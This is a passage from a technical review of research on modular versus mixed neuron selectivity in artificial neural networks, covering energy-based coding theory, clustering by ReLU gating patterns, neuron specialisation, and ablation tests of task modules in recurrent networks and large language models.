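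Suppose one neuron carries two variables, so its activity is $w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + b$. The bias $b$ has to be large enough to keep the activity from going below zero, and a larger bias uses more energy. The alternative is to use two neurons, one for each variable, with biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. If the variables are uncorrelated, mixing them costs less when

$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

For example, let both variables range from −1 to 1 and both weights be 1. Separate neurons need biases of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. If both variables can be −1 at once, a mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, for a penalty of 4, so separate neurons are better. If the variables are never very low together, so that their sum stays above −1.2, a bias of 1.2 is enough and the penalty is 1.44, so mixing is better. The two options are equal when the lowest possible sum is $-\sqrt{2}$, about −1.41.

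The general condition adds a term for correlations. Measure each variable from its average, and choose its sign so that it extends no further below zero than above it. The best network is modular if every weighted combination of two or more variables satisfies

$$\left(\min_i\, w \cdot s^{(i)}\right)^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k \rangle > \sum_j \left(w_j \min_i s_j^{(i)}\right)^2$$

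where $i$ runs over the examples. If even one combination fails, at least some neurons in the best network are mixed. The condition depends mainly on whether extreme values can occur together. Variables can be strongly correlated and still get separate neurons, provided all the extreme combinations occur.

Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this with two datasets that differed by one extreme example. Removing that example changed the best network from modular to mixed. They also trained nonlinear networks to report which of nine regions of an image contained the single lit pixel, and where in that region it was. Removing extreme combinations of region and position made the neurons increasingly mixed, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more. The same trend appeared in an autoencoder, a model of realistic images and several recurrent networks.

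The theory may also explain two conflicting results from animals' brains. In one experiment, neurons that track an animal's position also responded to rewards, while in the other they tracked position alone. Rewards stayed in fixed places throughout the day in the first experiment, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the second, periods with fixed rewards alternated with periods in which rewards appeared at random. Dorrell and colleagues simulated both arrangements, and the artificial neurons came to respond to both position and reward only when every room had fixed rewards.

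They also show how neurons can appear mixed when they are not. A simulated animal kept track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the neurons following the third responded to both. A researcher could make the same mistake about a network's modules if their list of contexts leaves out a variable the network uses.

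The theory assumes that the network reproduces its variables perfectly, which makes a very rare example count as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored the rarest examples. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) removed another restriction by allowing the inputs to be linear mixtures of the variables. If two variables affect the inputs in similar ways, keeping the weights small favours encoding them similarly. This can turn a modular optimum into a mixed one, or the reverse.

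In the contextual task, every object occurs in every context. Jarvis and colleagues found neurons that combine objects and contexts, whereas the theory would predict separate neurons for objects and contexts if only range mattered. These are compatible because the task requires a nonlinear combination of object and context, and Dorrell and colleagues accept that such tasks are another source of mixed selectivity. Jarvis and colleagues also used no energy penalty, and the pixel networks in Dorrell and colleagues' work stopped separating the two variables without the energy constraints.

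The two accounts could imply different outcomes when such a penalty is present. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington show that, for sufficiently wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and penalties of this kind, finding the best pattern of similarities between the hidden responses is a convex problem, so every local optimum is also a global one. If training reaches an optimum, the order in which pathways grew can affect the final pattern only by selecting among equally good solutions. An early lead could therefore explain which modules appear first without explaining which ones last. Training networks on the contextual task with penalties on activity and weights would show whether the two-context groups persist.

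## Grouping inputs by the neurons they activate

Researchers can also group the columns of a gating matrix. Each column records which neurons one input activates. Inputs with similar columns activate nearly the same neurons, so the network applies nearly the same linear map to them.

The usual measure of similarity is the Hamming distance, the number of neurons that are on for one input and off for the other. In the six-neuron matrix from the start of the report, the columns for contexts A and B differ only in neurons 4 and 5, so their distance is 2. Context C is at a distance of 3 from both, but only because neurons 3 and 6 have the same gates, so the same difference counts twice. Without neuron 6, all three distances would be 2.

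Grouping the columns of that matrix separates the three contexts perfectly, even though no neuron is used in only one of them. A clean group of inputs is therefore not evidence of a module devoted to those inputs, because different contexts can activate different combinations of the same few modules.

### The polytope lens

In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed describing networks by these combinations of active neurons. They called the idea the "polytope lens" because the inputs that share a combination form a polytope, a flat-sided region of input space. They wanted an alternative to single neurons and to directions (fixed weighted sums of neuron activations), since both often respond to unrelated things.

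A region's binary code has a 1 for every neuron that is on, and it can cover any number of consecutive layers. The code identifies both a region in the input space of the first of those layers and the pathway of active neurons that carry the signal onwards.

Two regions that share a boundary have codes that differ in one neuron, so their linear maps differ only by that neuron's contribution. Unless some weights are unusually large, regions with similar codes should therefore have similar maps. A network can treat two inputs alike by placing them in nearby regions. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature might be a group of nearby regions.

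They looked for these groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups of points. They first applied it to raw activations from the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. Most of the clusters in both networks had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or an emotional state.

They then clustered binary codes from the smallest version of GPT-2, using the Hamming distance. One cluster in the early layers contained "http" and "https", and one in later layers contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials. These examples are encouraging, but the claim that most clusters have one meaning is about the raw activations, not the binary codes.

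Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that the codes worked, because a code leaves out how active each neuron is. Their explanation is that each 1 or 0 places the input on one side of a flat boundary. Many boundaries together confine the input to a small region, so the code still contains much of the information about how active the neurons are.

### Nearby inputs often share a meaning anyway

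If a code is a rough record of where an input lies, codes will produce sensible clusters whenever nearby inputs have similar meanings, so such clusters are not evidence that the gates are especially important. Black and colleagues say that small regions of activation space should have one meaning because networks compute fairly smooth functions, and that nearest-neighbour search works for the same reason. They expect any clustering method that groups nearby activations or codes to give similar results.

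They also had some success with non-negative matrix factorisation, which ignores gates and describes activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They used it to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2. These directions appeared to have largely single meanings, even though each could cross many regions.

For a fairer test, Black and colleagues accounted for distance by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the straight-line distance between their activations. If the boundaries were unrelated to meaning, this ratio should be about the same for same-class and different-class pairs. It was lower for same-class pairs in the trained InceptionV1 but not in an untrained copy. The gap was statistically clear and grew towards the output, but it was small. Training seems to put extra boundaries between classes, though the difference between two codes still mostly reflects how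 far apart the activations are.

Black and colleagues found less support for another prediction, that the predicted class would change where polytope boundaries were dense as they scaled a layer's activity up or down. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activity and zero, but many class changes occurred when they scaled the activity up, where boundaries were sparse. They were unsure whether the polytope lens was worth the extra complexity.

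A small example shows more clearly that grouping inputs by gates can differ from grouping them by distance. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, put inputs in the same group only if they activate exactly the same neurons, then describe each group by its linear map. In their test task, each input has ten binary features. The target is 1 if features 1 and 3 are both on, or if feature 2 is on and feature 3 is off. The other seven features don't affect the target.

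They trained a network with hidden layers of four and two neurons, adding a penalty on activity. It solved the task perfectly and had three groups. In one, every neuron was off and the prediction was 0. Each of the other two covered one half of the rule, and its linear map gave no weight to the input missing from that half, such as input 2 for "1 and 3".

Two inputs in the same group can differ in eight of their ten values, while changing only the third value can move an input to another group. The network therefore sorted inputs by the rule that applied to them rather than by overall similarity.

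Without the penalty, the network was just as accurate but had eight groups, one for each combination of the three relevant inputs. The number of column patterns therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

The groups were less clear-cut on real data. A network of the same size, trained to predict who survived the Titanic, put 16% of passengers in a group of first-class women, 4% in a group of third-class men, and the other 80% in one mixed group. Picchiotti and Gori acknowledge that their method could produce too many groups in practice. Exact matching is unlikely to work for much larger networks, where many patterns occur for only one example.

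### Neurons that specialise in one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues generated data with known clusters, so they could check whether individual neurons had specialised in them. Their first experiment used 25 equally common clusters and examples with 60 inputs:

- **Inputs 1 to 25** identify the cluster. In cluster $c$, input $c$ is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0.
- **Inputs 26 to 50** vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. In cluster $c$, only input $25+c$ affects the target.
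- **Inputs 51 to 60** are irrelevant.

The target is

$$y = g_c(x_{25+c}) + \text{a little noise}$$

where $g_c$ is a curve that belongs to the cluster. Nine clusters use a quadratic, seven a cubic, three a sine and six a hyperbolic tangent. The network has to determine which cluster an example is in, find the input that matters there and apply the right curve to it. It never sees the cluster labels.

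They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on 500,000 examples, starting from small weights. They then scored each neuron in two ways. The specialization score compares its incoming weights, $w_j$, with the directions that matter in a cluster:

$$S_{j,c} = \frac{\sqrt{(w_j \cdot \mu_c)^2 + (w_j \cdot v_c)^2}}{\lVert w_j \rVert}, \qquad S_j = \max_c S_{j,c}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the direction of the input that identifies cluster $c$, and $v_c$ is the direction of the input that determines the target in that cluster. A neuron counts as specialised if $S_j$ is at least 0.9, meaning at least 81% of its squared weight is on those two inputs.

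The monosemanticity score measures how much of the neuron's activity comes from the cluster it specialises in:

$$M_j = \frac{\langle h_j^2 \rangle_c}{\sum_r \langle h_j^2 \rangle_r}$$

where $\langle h_j^2 \rangle_r$ is the neuron's mean squared output on examples from cluster $r$. A neuron that responds equally to all 25 clusters scores 0.04, and one that responds only to its own cluster scores 1.

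A neuron can score high on $S_j$ and low on $M_j$. If all its weight is on the input that determines cluster $c$'s target, then $S_j$ is 1. But that input varies the same way in every cluster, so the neuron responds equally to all of them and $M_j$ is 0.04. To respond selectively, it also needs weight on the identifying input and a negative bias. With a weight of 4 on the identifying input, a weight of 1 on the other and a bias of −3, it would be on for about 81% of examples from its own cluster and 0.4% of the rest, and its $M_j$ would be about 0.99.

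The table shows averages over three training runs for each activation function. "Active" neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance. For ReLU, a neuron's importance is the size of its incoming weights multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, share of active | Mean $M_j$ of specialised | $M_j$ above 0.5, share of specialised | Test error |
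|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 65.7% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 45.7% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 95.6% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 71.8% | 0.005 |

When Abedsoltan and colleagues gave the weights random directions but kept the total weight on each block of inputs the same, no neurons passed the 0.9 threshold, so the specialisation is not due to chance. However, multiplying the two percentages shows that only about 10% of active ReLU neurons were specialised and responded mostly to their own cluster. The researchers calculated $M_j$ only for specialised neurons, so these results don't show what the 84% of active neurons that were not specialised respond to.

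The equivalent figure for ReGLU is about 42%. A ReGLU neuron passes one weighted sum through a ReLU, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum with its own weights. The first sum can detect the cluster while the second reads the input that determines the target. An ordinary ReLU neuron has to do both with the same weights, which probably makes it harder for the neuron to be selective.

A network with more selective neurons is not necessarily more accurate. SwiGLU, a smooth variant of ReGLU, had less than half of ReGLU's test error despite its lower monosemanticity scores.

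ReLU neurons were more selective in two further experiments, which used 50 clusters and 40 inputs. The clusters' directions overlapped, so no single input identified a cluster. When one direction determined each cluster's target, 22.2% of active ReLU neurons were specialised, and 99.5% of those had an $M_j$ above 0.5. With three such directions per cluster, the figures were 24.3% and 99.8%.

### Why a neuron settles on one cluster

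Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that specialisation occurs in a simplified version of the task, where every cluster uses the same cubic curve, the data is unlimited, and the weights start extremely small. Early in training, each ReLU neuron's weights turn towards the two directions that matter in a single cluster.

At this stage the neurons hardly affect one another, and each turns towards the direction that correlates best with the target. Let $b_c$ and $\rho_c$ be the neuron's alignment with $\mu_c$ and $v_c$, and let $\varphi$ be the bell curve of the normal distribution. Cluster $c$ adds an amount to the correlation whose size is proportional to

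$$b_c\, \varphi(b_c)\, \rho_c^3$$

Suppose a neuron divides its alignment equally between two clusters. Both $b_c$ and $\rho_c$ shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so each cluster contributes about a quarter of what it would if the neuron aligned with it alone, and the total is about half. The neuron can increase its correlation by moving towards either cluster, so an even split is unstable.

A neuron's random starting weights determine which cluster it settles on, and each cluster is equally likely. By the paper's formula, 196 neurons give at least a 99% chance that every one of the 25 clusters has at least one neuron. The proof covers only the direction of the weights early in training, and does not show that neurons stay off for inputs from other clusters.

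Specialisation also seems to reduce the amount of data needed. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared the networks with a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which predicts from the similarity between examples and learns one set of important directions for the whole dataset. The two did about equally well with one or two clusters, but the networks were clearly better with more. A second theorem shows that the amount of data a suitable network needs grows polynomially with the number of clusters, while the amount an RFM needs grows faster than any polynomial. The proof constructs a network of specialised neurons, so it shows that a good solution exists but not that gradient descent would find it.

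### Using the learned clusters to route inputs

If a network has learned the clusters, another model should be able to use them. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this on new data with 20 inputs and between two and 50 clusters. Ten inputs carried information about the cluster, and the other ten determined the target. They trained a ReLU network without cluster labels, froze it, and calculated each active neuron's share of the total contribution to the output for every example:

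$$p_j(x) = \frac{|a_j|\, \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)}{\sum_k |a_k|\, \text{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's outgoing weight and $b_j$ its bias. They then grouped the examples by these shares, using k-means with the true number of clusters. For each group they fitted a separate predictor, which gave more weight to the directions read by the neurons that contributed most there. For a new example, they found the nearest centroid and used that group's predictor.

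The separate RFMs consistently outperformed a single RFM fitted to all the data, and performed nearly as well as RFMs fitted with the true cluster labels. The network had therefore learned enough to direct each input to a suitable predictor.

This test used more information than whether each gate was open or closed. A closed gate makes $p_j$ zero, but an open one leaves a value that depends on how active the neuron is. Repeating the test with 1 for every open gate and 0 for every closed one would show how much of the result depends on the gates.

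The earlier objection about nearness applies here too, since k-means might have found the same clusters in the raw inputs. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not test this, but a short calculation suggests that k-means on the raw inputs would fail in most cases. K-means is designed to find the grouping that reduces squared error the most. The cluster centres all lie at distance 1 from the origin, so separating the true clusters reduces the error per example by at most 1. Splitting the data at zero along one of the inputs that determine the target reduces it by $2/\pi \approx 0.64$, even though those inputs carry no information about the cluster.

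With five clusters, k-means could split two of those inputs to make four groups and reduce the error by 1.27, and with 50 clusters it could split five inputs to make 32 groups and reduce the error by 3.18. The true clusters are the better choice for k-means only when there are two of them. The trained network must therefore have given the identifying inputs more weight than their variance alone would justify. The result does not prove that a network is necessary, because a clustering method that looks for tight clumps in the raw data might still do well.

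### Why the contextual task gave mixed modules

Training on Jarvis and colleagues' contextual task produced neurons that serve all the contexts or all but one, whereas training on the clustered data produced many that serve only one cluster. In both cases, the networks began with small weights and each example belonged to exactly one context or cluster. The difference most likely comes from how much the solution for one context helps in the others.

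An always-on pathway would achieve almost nothing on the clustered data, although in the worked example of the contextual task it could get two-thirds of the way to the right answer. Input 26 varies in all 25 clusters but matters only in the first, so the best always-on linear pathway would give it 1/25 of the slope it needs in that cluster.

Even that small gain is possible for only nine clusters. The other 16 use quadratic and cubic curves that have no linear correlation with their inputs, so an always-on linear pathway could learn nothing about them, as in the exclusive-or task. A linear pathway shared by two of the nine could reach half the slope each needs, but it would also add errors to each cluster from the other's input.

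This account is untested, and the number of contexts also differs between the studies. An experiment could make the same input determine the target in every cluster but keep the curves different. If the account is right, more neurons should then respond to several clusters. Comparing the existing neurons by type of curve would be an easier check, because clusters with sine or hyperbolic tangent curves should share more neurons.

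### What the signs contain without the sizes

The clustered data is artificial, and the routing test depended partly on how active each neuron was. Göring and colleagues used real images in their experiments on the signs and sizes of neurons' outputs. A ReLU neuron's gate is open when the sign is positive and closed when it is negative.

Their nearest-neighbour vote labels each test image from the 15 training images with the most similar last-layer signs. They tried it on 540 classifiers, covering every combination of three architectures, four activation functions, three datasets, five amounts of training data and three random seeds. Across these models, the vote's accuracy was close to the network's own.

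In a separate set of networks of different widths and depths, the gap was below three percentage points for networks that were wide and deep enough, but substantial for narrow or shallow ones. One network close to the transition between these two groups, with eight layers of 1,024 neurons, classified 82.6% of images correctly, compared with about 78% for the vote.

They mainly compared the sign-based vote with the network itself. A vote based on the full activations might work just as well, in which case the signs would be enough to classify images without being special. As with the polytope lens, images of the same class might share signs just because the network places them close together.

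A further experiment by Göring and colleagues partly addresses this. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers with an extra penalty that pushed apart the gating patterns of same-class images. The networks still classified at least 97% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy in the main example fell to about 40%. On average, only about a third of an image's five nearest neighbours by gating pattern now belonged to its class.

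A network can therefore fit its training data without giving similar images similar gating patterns. The experiment also suggests that shared patterns help a network handle new images. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not fully isolate this effect, because such a strong penalty might have damaged other useful properties.

Flipping signs ruined accuracy, whereas random sizes left residual networks 93–95% accurate. But the test with random sizes kept the correct signs in place, so it doesn't show that networks can do almost entirely without the sizes. Göring and colleagues first ran each image through the undamaged network, stored the signs from every layer, and restored them at each layer when they replaced the sizes. They let the damage spread when they flipped signs.

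Restoring the signs makes a large difference, because the sizes in one layer help to determine the signs in the next. In the two-input example from the start of the report, the inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ open the same gates in the first layer, but the first neuron in the second layer is on for one and off for the other, depending on which of two first-layer outputs is larger. Random sizes would often set that gate wrongly. Restoring the stored sign sets it as the correct sizes would have.

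When every size in every layer is random, the last hidden layer has the correct signs but random sizes. The network's output depends only on that layer, so randomising the sizes in earlier layers has no further effect. The 93–95% result is therefore mainly evidence that the last layer's signs are enough to identify the class. It supports the result from the nearest-neighbour vote, but it does not show that the network could have found those signs without the sizes, which Göring and colleagues say they did not set out to test.

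Sizes mattered more in the plain feedforward networks. With random sizes and correct signs, accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points for ReLU, 34 for GELU and 32 for SiLU, but only about 2 for tanh. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. Tanh gives outputs of equal size for inputs of 1 and −1, whereas ReLU gives 1 and 0. Their formula seems to give closed ReLU neurons a random nonzero output, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from damage to the gates.

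Depth also made a difference. Göring and colleagues built a sign-only version of each network by replacing the size of every activation in the last hidden layer with that neuron's average size for the same sign. In networks with one hidden layer, this version agreed with the original on fewer than 35% of images at every width they tested. In networks with at least four layers of 64 or more neurons, agreement was above 80%.

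Their explanation treats each sign as a vote for or against a class. If the votes favour the right class on average, their total grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the error from ignoring sizes grows roughly with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the neurons would then roughly double the total relative to the error. Width helps only if the votes favour the right class on average, and in networks with one hidden layer they usually did not.

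This is compatible with describing a network as gated pathways, because the pathways' linear maps still calculate the sizes. It is more of a problem for methods that keep only the binary codes, particularly in shallow networks. Göring and colleagues tested only small image datasets, so it is unclear whether their results apply to language models.

### Softer gates for explaining single images

The gating pattern for a single image can also be partly accidental, because some neurons are so close to their thresholds that a tiny change to the image would switch them. In *Tapping into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) tried to reduce these neurons' influence when explaining the decisions of three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

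The network's linear map for a given image gives each pixel's effect on the score for a class. This is the gradient of the score, and it usually looks like noise. Satkiewicz runs the network normally, but replaces each gate in the gradient calculation with

$$\text{gate}(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h/0.3}}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's pre-activation. At $h = 0.03$ the usual gate is 1 and the soft gate is about 0.52. At $h = -0.03$ they are 0 and 0.48. Crossing zero therefore barely changes the neuron's influence, while a strongly active neuron keeps a gate close to 1.

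Satkiewicz calls the modified gradients "excitation pullbacks". In all three classifiers, the pullbacks showed recognisable features of the chosen class. Changing an image in the direction of its pullback for a few steps made those features visible in the image. The same setting worked for all three classifiers, although a newer version of one gave less clear results.

This suggests that one exact gating pattern is a poor unit of explanation, and that blending it with similar patterns may reveal more. The soft gates also depend on the size of the pre-activation, so the results are another reason to keep some information about size. But the evidence is pictures judged by eye, and the modified gradient is no longer the linear map that the network applies to the image. Satkiewicz did not group inputs, so it is unknown whether images with similar soft gates would form meaningful groups.

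## Testing modules by removing them

Neurons that are active together may not work together, since they can affect different outputs. A gating matrix shows when each neuron is on, but not whether anything depends on it. Ablation tests this directly by switching off part of a network to see what stops working.

Removing neurons often has effects that their activity would not suggest. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that removing a single neuron usually had little effect on a classifier's accuracy, and that the effect did not correlate strongly with how selectively the neuron responded to one class. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), the neurons most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active for it. Classes with similar images did not always share a pattern of activity or of damage after ablation.

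Ablation cannot replace clustering because there are far too many groups of neurons to test. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes testing every combination as an NP-hard problem and notes that some researchers cluster similar neurons, then ablate the clusters.

### Why the damage has to go both ways

Suppose a network gets 90% of arithmetic questions and 90% of grammar questions right. Removing one group of neurons lowers arithmetic to 60% and leaves grammar unchanged. The group could be an arithmetic module, or arithmetic could be more fragile, so that almost any damage would harm it first. If removing a different group lowers grammar to 70% and arithmetic only to 85%, fragility cannot explain both results. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and neuroscientists regard it as the best evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts of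 the brain.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla combine the four changes in accuracy into one index:

$$\text{index} = \max\left(0,\; \min(T_A, T_B) - \max(C_A, C_B)\right)$$

$T_A$ and $T_B$ are the targeted drops, such as the fall in arithmetic performance when the arithmetic group is removed. $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the collateral drops in the other task. In the example, the smaller targeted drop is 0.20 and the larger collateral drop is 0.05, so the index is 0.15.

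A double dissociation does not prove that each task has its own module. In the contextual task Jarvis and colleagues studied, one pathway is on in contexts A and B, and another is on in A and C. Removing the AB pathway would harm A and B but not C, where it is already off. Removing the AC pathway would harm A and C but not B. A researcher who tested only contexts B and C would find a double dissociation and might conclude that each has its own module, although context A needs both pathways.

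### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues argue that a network can be modular even if none of its neurons is specialised. For example, suppose that task A depends on a signal $a$, task B depends on a signal $b$, and the network stores both signals in two neurons.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | What separates the signals |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | Choosing neurons |
| $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ | A rotation |
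| $a+b$ | $b$ | A more general linear map |

In the top row, removing one neuron removes one signal. Saha and colleagues call this unit-level modularity.

In the middle row, removing either neuron damages both signals. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one new axis that carries only $a$ and another that carries only $b$, apart from its sign. In this case, called orthogonal modularity, the modules are subspaces, or sets of directions in the network's activity, and every neuron contributes to both.

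In the bottom row, which shows linear modularity, the two signals lie along directions that are not at right angles, so no rotation separates them. They can still be recovered, because subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives $a$. To remove $b$, one calculates both signals, sets $b$ to zero and converts back to neuron values, which leaves $a$ in neuron 1 and nothing in neuron 2.

Each level includes the ones before it. The linear level allows any invertible map, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. Without this limit, a map could separate two nearly identical directions by magnifying tiny differences between them.

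Saha and colleagues find the subspaces by training a map that divides a network's activity into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. A linear readout from each task's part has to produce the right answers for that task. They then run the original network on new trials. At every time step they apply the map, set one part to zero, convert the result back into neuron activity and let the network continue.

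### What happened in recurrent networks

The main test used 256-neuron recurrent networks, each trained on 11 tasks involving perception, memory and decisions. The researchers chose two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network must respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used tanh, and others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive.

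| Level | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An answer counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so random answers would be correct 20% of the time. An index of about 0.8 is therefore a realistic maximum, and the softplus networks came close to it.

For the neuron-level test, Saha and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. In the tanh networks, 30% of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. Removing these apparently specialised neurons caused so much collateral damage that the index was zero. A learned assignment of neurons to tasks gave an index of only 0.08.

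Small differences between levels mean less than large ones. Rotations are linear maps, so the best linear map cannot be worse than the best rotation, yet the linear map found in the softplus networks scored slightly lower than the rotation. The search for a linear map also started from the learned rotation and kept the best version it found, judged by an estimate of the targeted drops, so some improvement from one level to the next was likely. The jump from 0.00 to 0.37 in the tanh networks is much harder to explain this way.

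The tanh result means that failing to find groups by clustering neurons is not evidence that a network lacks modules. Johnston and Fusi's networks with mixed inputs had a similar organisation, in which the same neurons were active in both contexts but their activity lay along separate directions.

The softplus result is more encouraging, because softplus is close to ReLU and removing whole neurons worked well with softplus. The rotation still did better, which suggests that groups of neurons capture the division only approximately. A gated description cannot easily use the rotation, because each gate belongs to one neuron and a rotated direction combines neurons that may be on and off at different times.

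### Whether a learned map can create the separation

A flexible map might find a division that means nothing to the network. Saha and colleagues tested this with ten tanh networks trained on a different problem. Each network received noisy signals about motion and colour, and had to report the direction of one of them, depending on a context signal. Choosing neurons or rotating the activity gave an index close to zero, but linear maps separated the two decisions:

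| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give an index of 0.31 − 0.04, or about 0.28. That is strong for a task with two possible answers, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and the largest expected drop is about 0.37. The remainder matters too, since removing it lowers accuracy on each task by about 15 percentage points.

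As a control, the researchers gave each network 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the learned map, but in different directions. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps in the same experiment. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. These controls rule out the possibility that any sufficiently flexible map would work. They are not very demanding, though, because a random set of directions is unlikely to contain most of what a task needs, and shuffling the answers removes any real relationship to learn.

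Tasks that share a computation provide a better control. Saha and colleagues tried to separate the task of choosing the stronger stimulus from two variants, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with a second set of stimuli to ignore. The index never rose above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings, so the method does not separate every pair of tasks it is given.

The researchers also remove the modules from the original network, so selective damage on new trials is a real property of that network. But the map influences which division they find, because they name two tasks in advance and training favors a split that suits those two. Another pair of tasks could produce a different split of the same activity. The results therefore show that two tasks can be separated, which is a weaker claim than saying the network consists of those two modules.

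### Finding information is not the same as removing it

In the same motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. Each accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in its signal. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can contain information about a variable even if the network does not depend on that direction.

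The paper's abstract says that content and style "dissociate under subspace ablation", but its tests on vision and language models measured retrieval and did not involve ablation. The researchers rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and trained maps to separate a content subspace from a style subspace. They then looked for each image's nearest neighbours in each subspace.

In the image classifier Swin Base, the style subspace found 16 times as many neighbours with the right style as the content subspace did. This ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 when the subspaces were limited to individual coordinates. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. ResNet classifiers showed almost no separation between style and content at any level.

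They got similar results when they separated syntax from meaning in three small language models. When they divided up single coordinates in GPT-2 XL, the part for syntax was no better than the part for meaning at finding a sentence with the same structure. When they used a linear map instead, the part for meaning was about 95% less accurate at this than the part for syntax.

These results show that the information is separable, but the models may not use it separately. To test this, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and checking whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements remain accurate.

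The failure of single coordinates is also weak evidence about gated neurons, because the tests used the average output of a late layer, while the gated neurons are inside the layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, this output is a running total that every layer adds to, and no activation function acts on its coordinates individually.

### Removing neurons from language models

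In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested those inner neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a different network in the human brain.

Every task consists of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying two numbers:

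$$\text{attribution} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activity on each version of the question, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two versions and the answer is sensitive to its activity. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model.

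The neurons were therefore selected using task labels. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Sorting the tasks into four clusters by these overlaps nearly recovered the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.78.

They then disabled one task's neurons and measured accuracy on another task. Their main method gave the neurons the activity they would have had on the alternative version of the question, instead of switching them off. In the table, the number before each slash is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, and the number after it is the drop in other domains, both in percentage points.

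| Domain of the neurons | Swapped, six models | Swapped, Qwen2.5-32B | Set to average, Qwen2.5-32B | Set to zero, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 / 0.5 | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 / 3.0 | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 / 4.1 | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

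The evidence is strongest for language. Disabling language neurons cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5. Disabling the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on the language tasks by only 0.4 points, so the dissociation holds in both directions. For social reasoning, the difference across the six models was not statistically significant in either direction.

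The size of these effects depends heavily on the method. Swapping in activity from the alternative question pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas setting a neuron to zero or to its average only removes its contribution. With the latter two methods, the language neurons' effect on their own domain fell from about 20 points to between 6 and 9, and the physical neurons' from 15 to between 2 and 4.

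Swapping can also hide neurons that several domains share. Suppose a model needs certain neurons to read the grammar of a physics question, and both versions of the question have the same grammar. Those neurons have nearly the same activity in both versions, so swapping it changes little. Setting activity to zero or to its average did less than one point of damage to other domains, which is reassuring. However, the grammar neurons would also have attribution scores near zero, so they might never have been selected. The groups contain neurons that distinguish one answer from another, and these may be only a small part of what each task needs.

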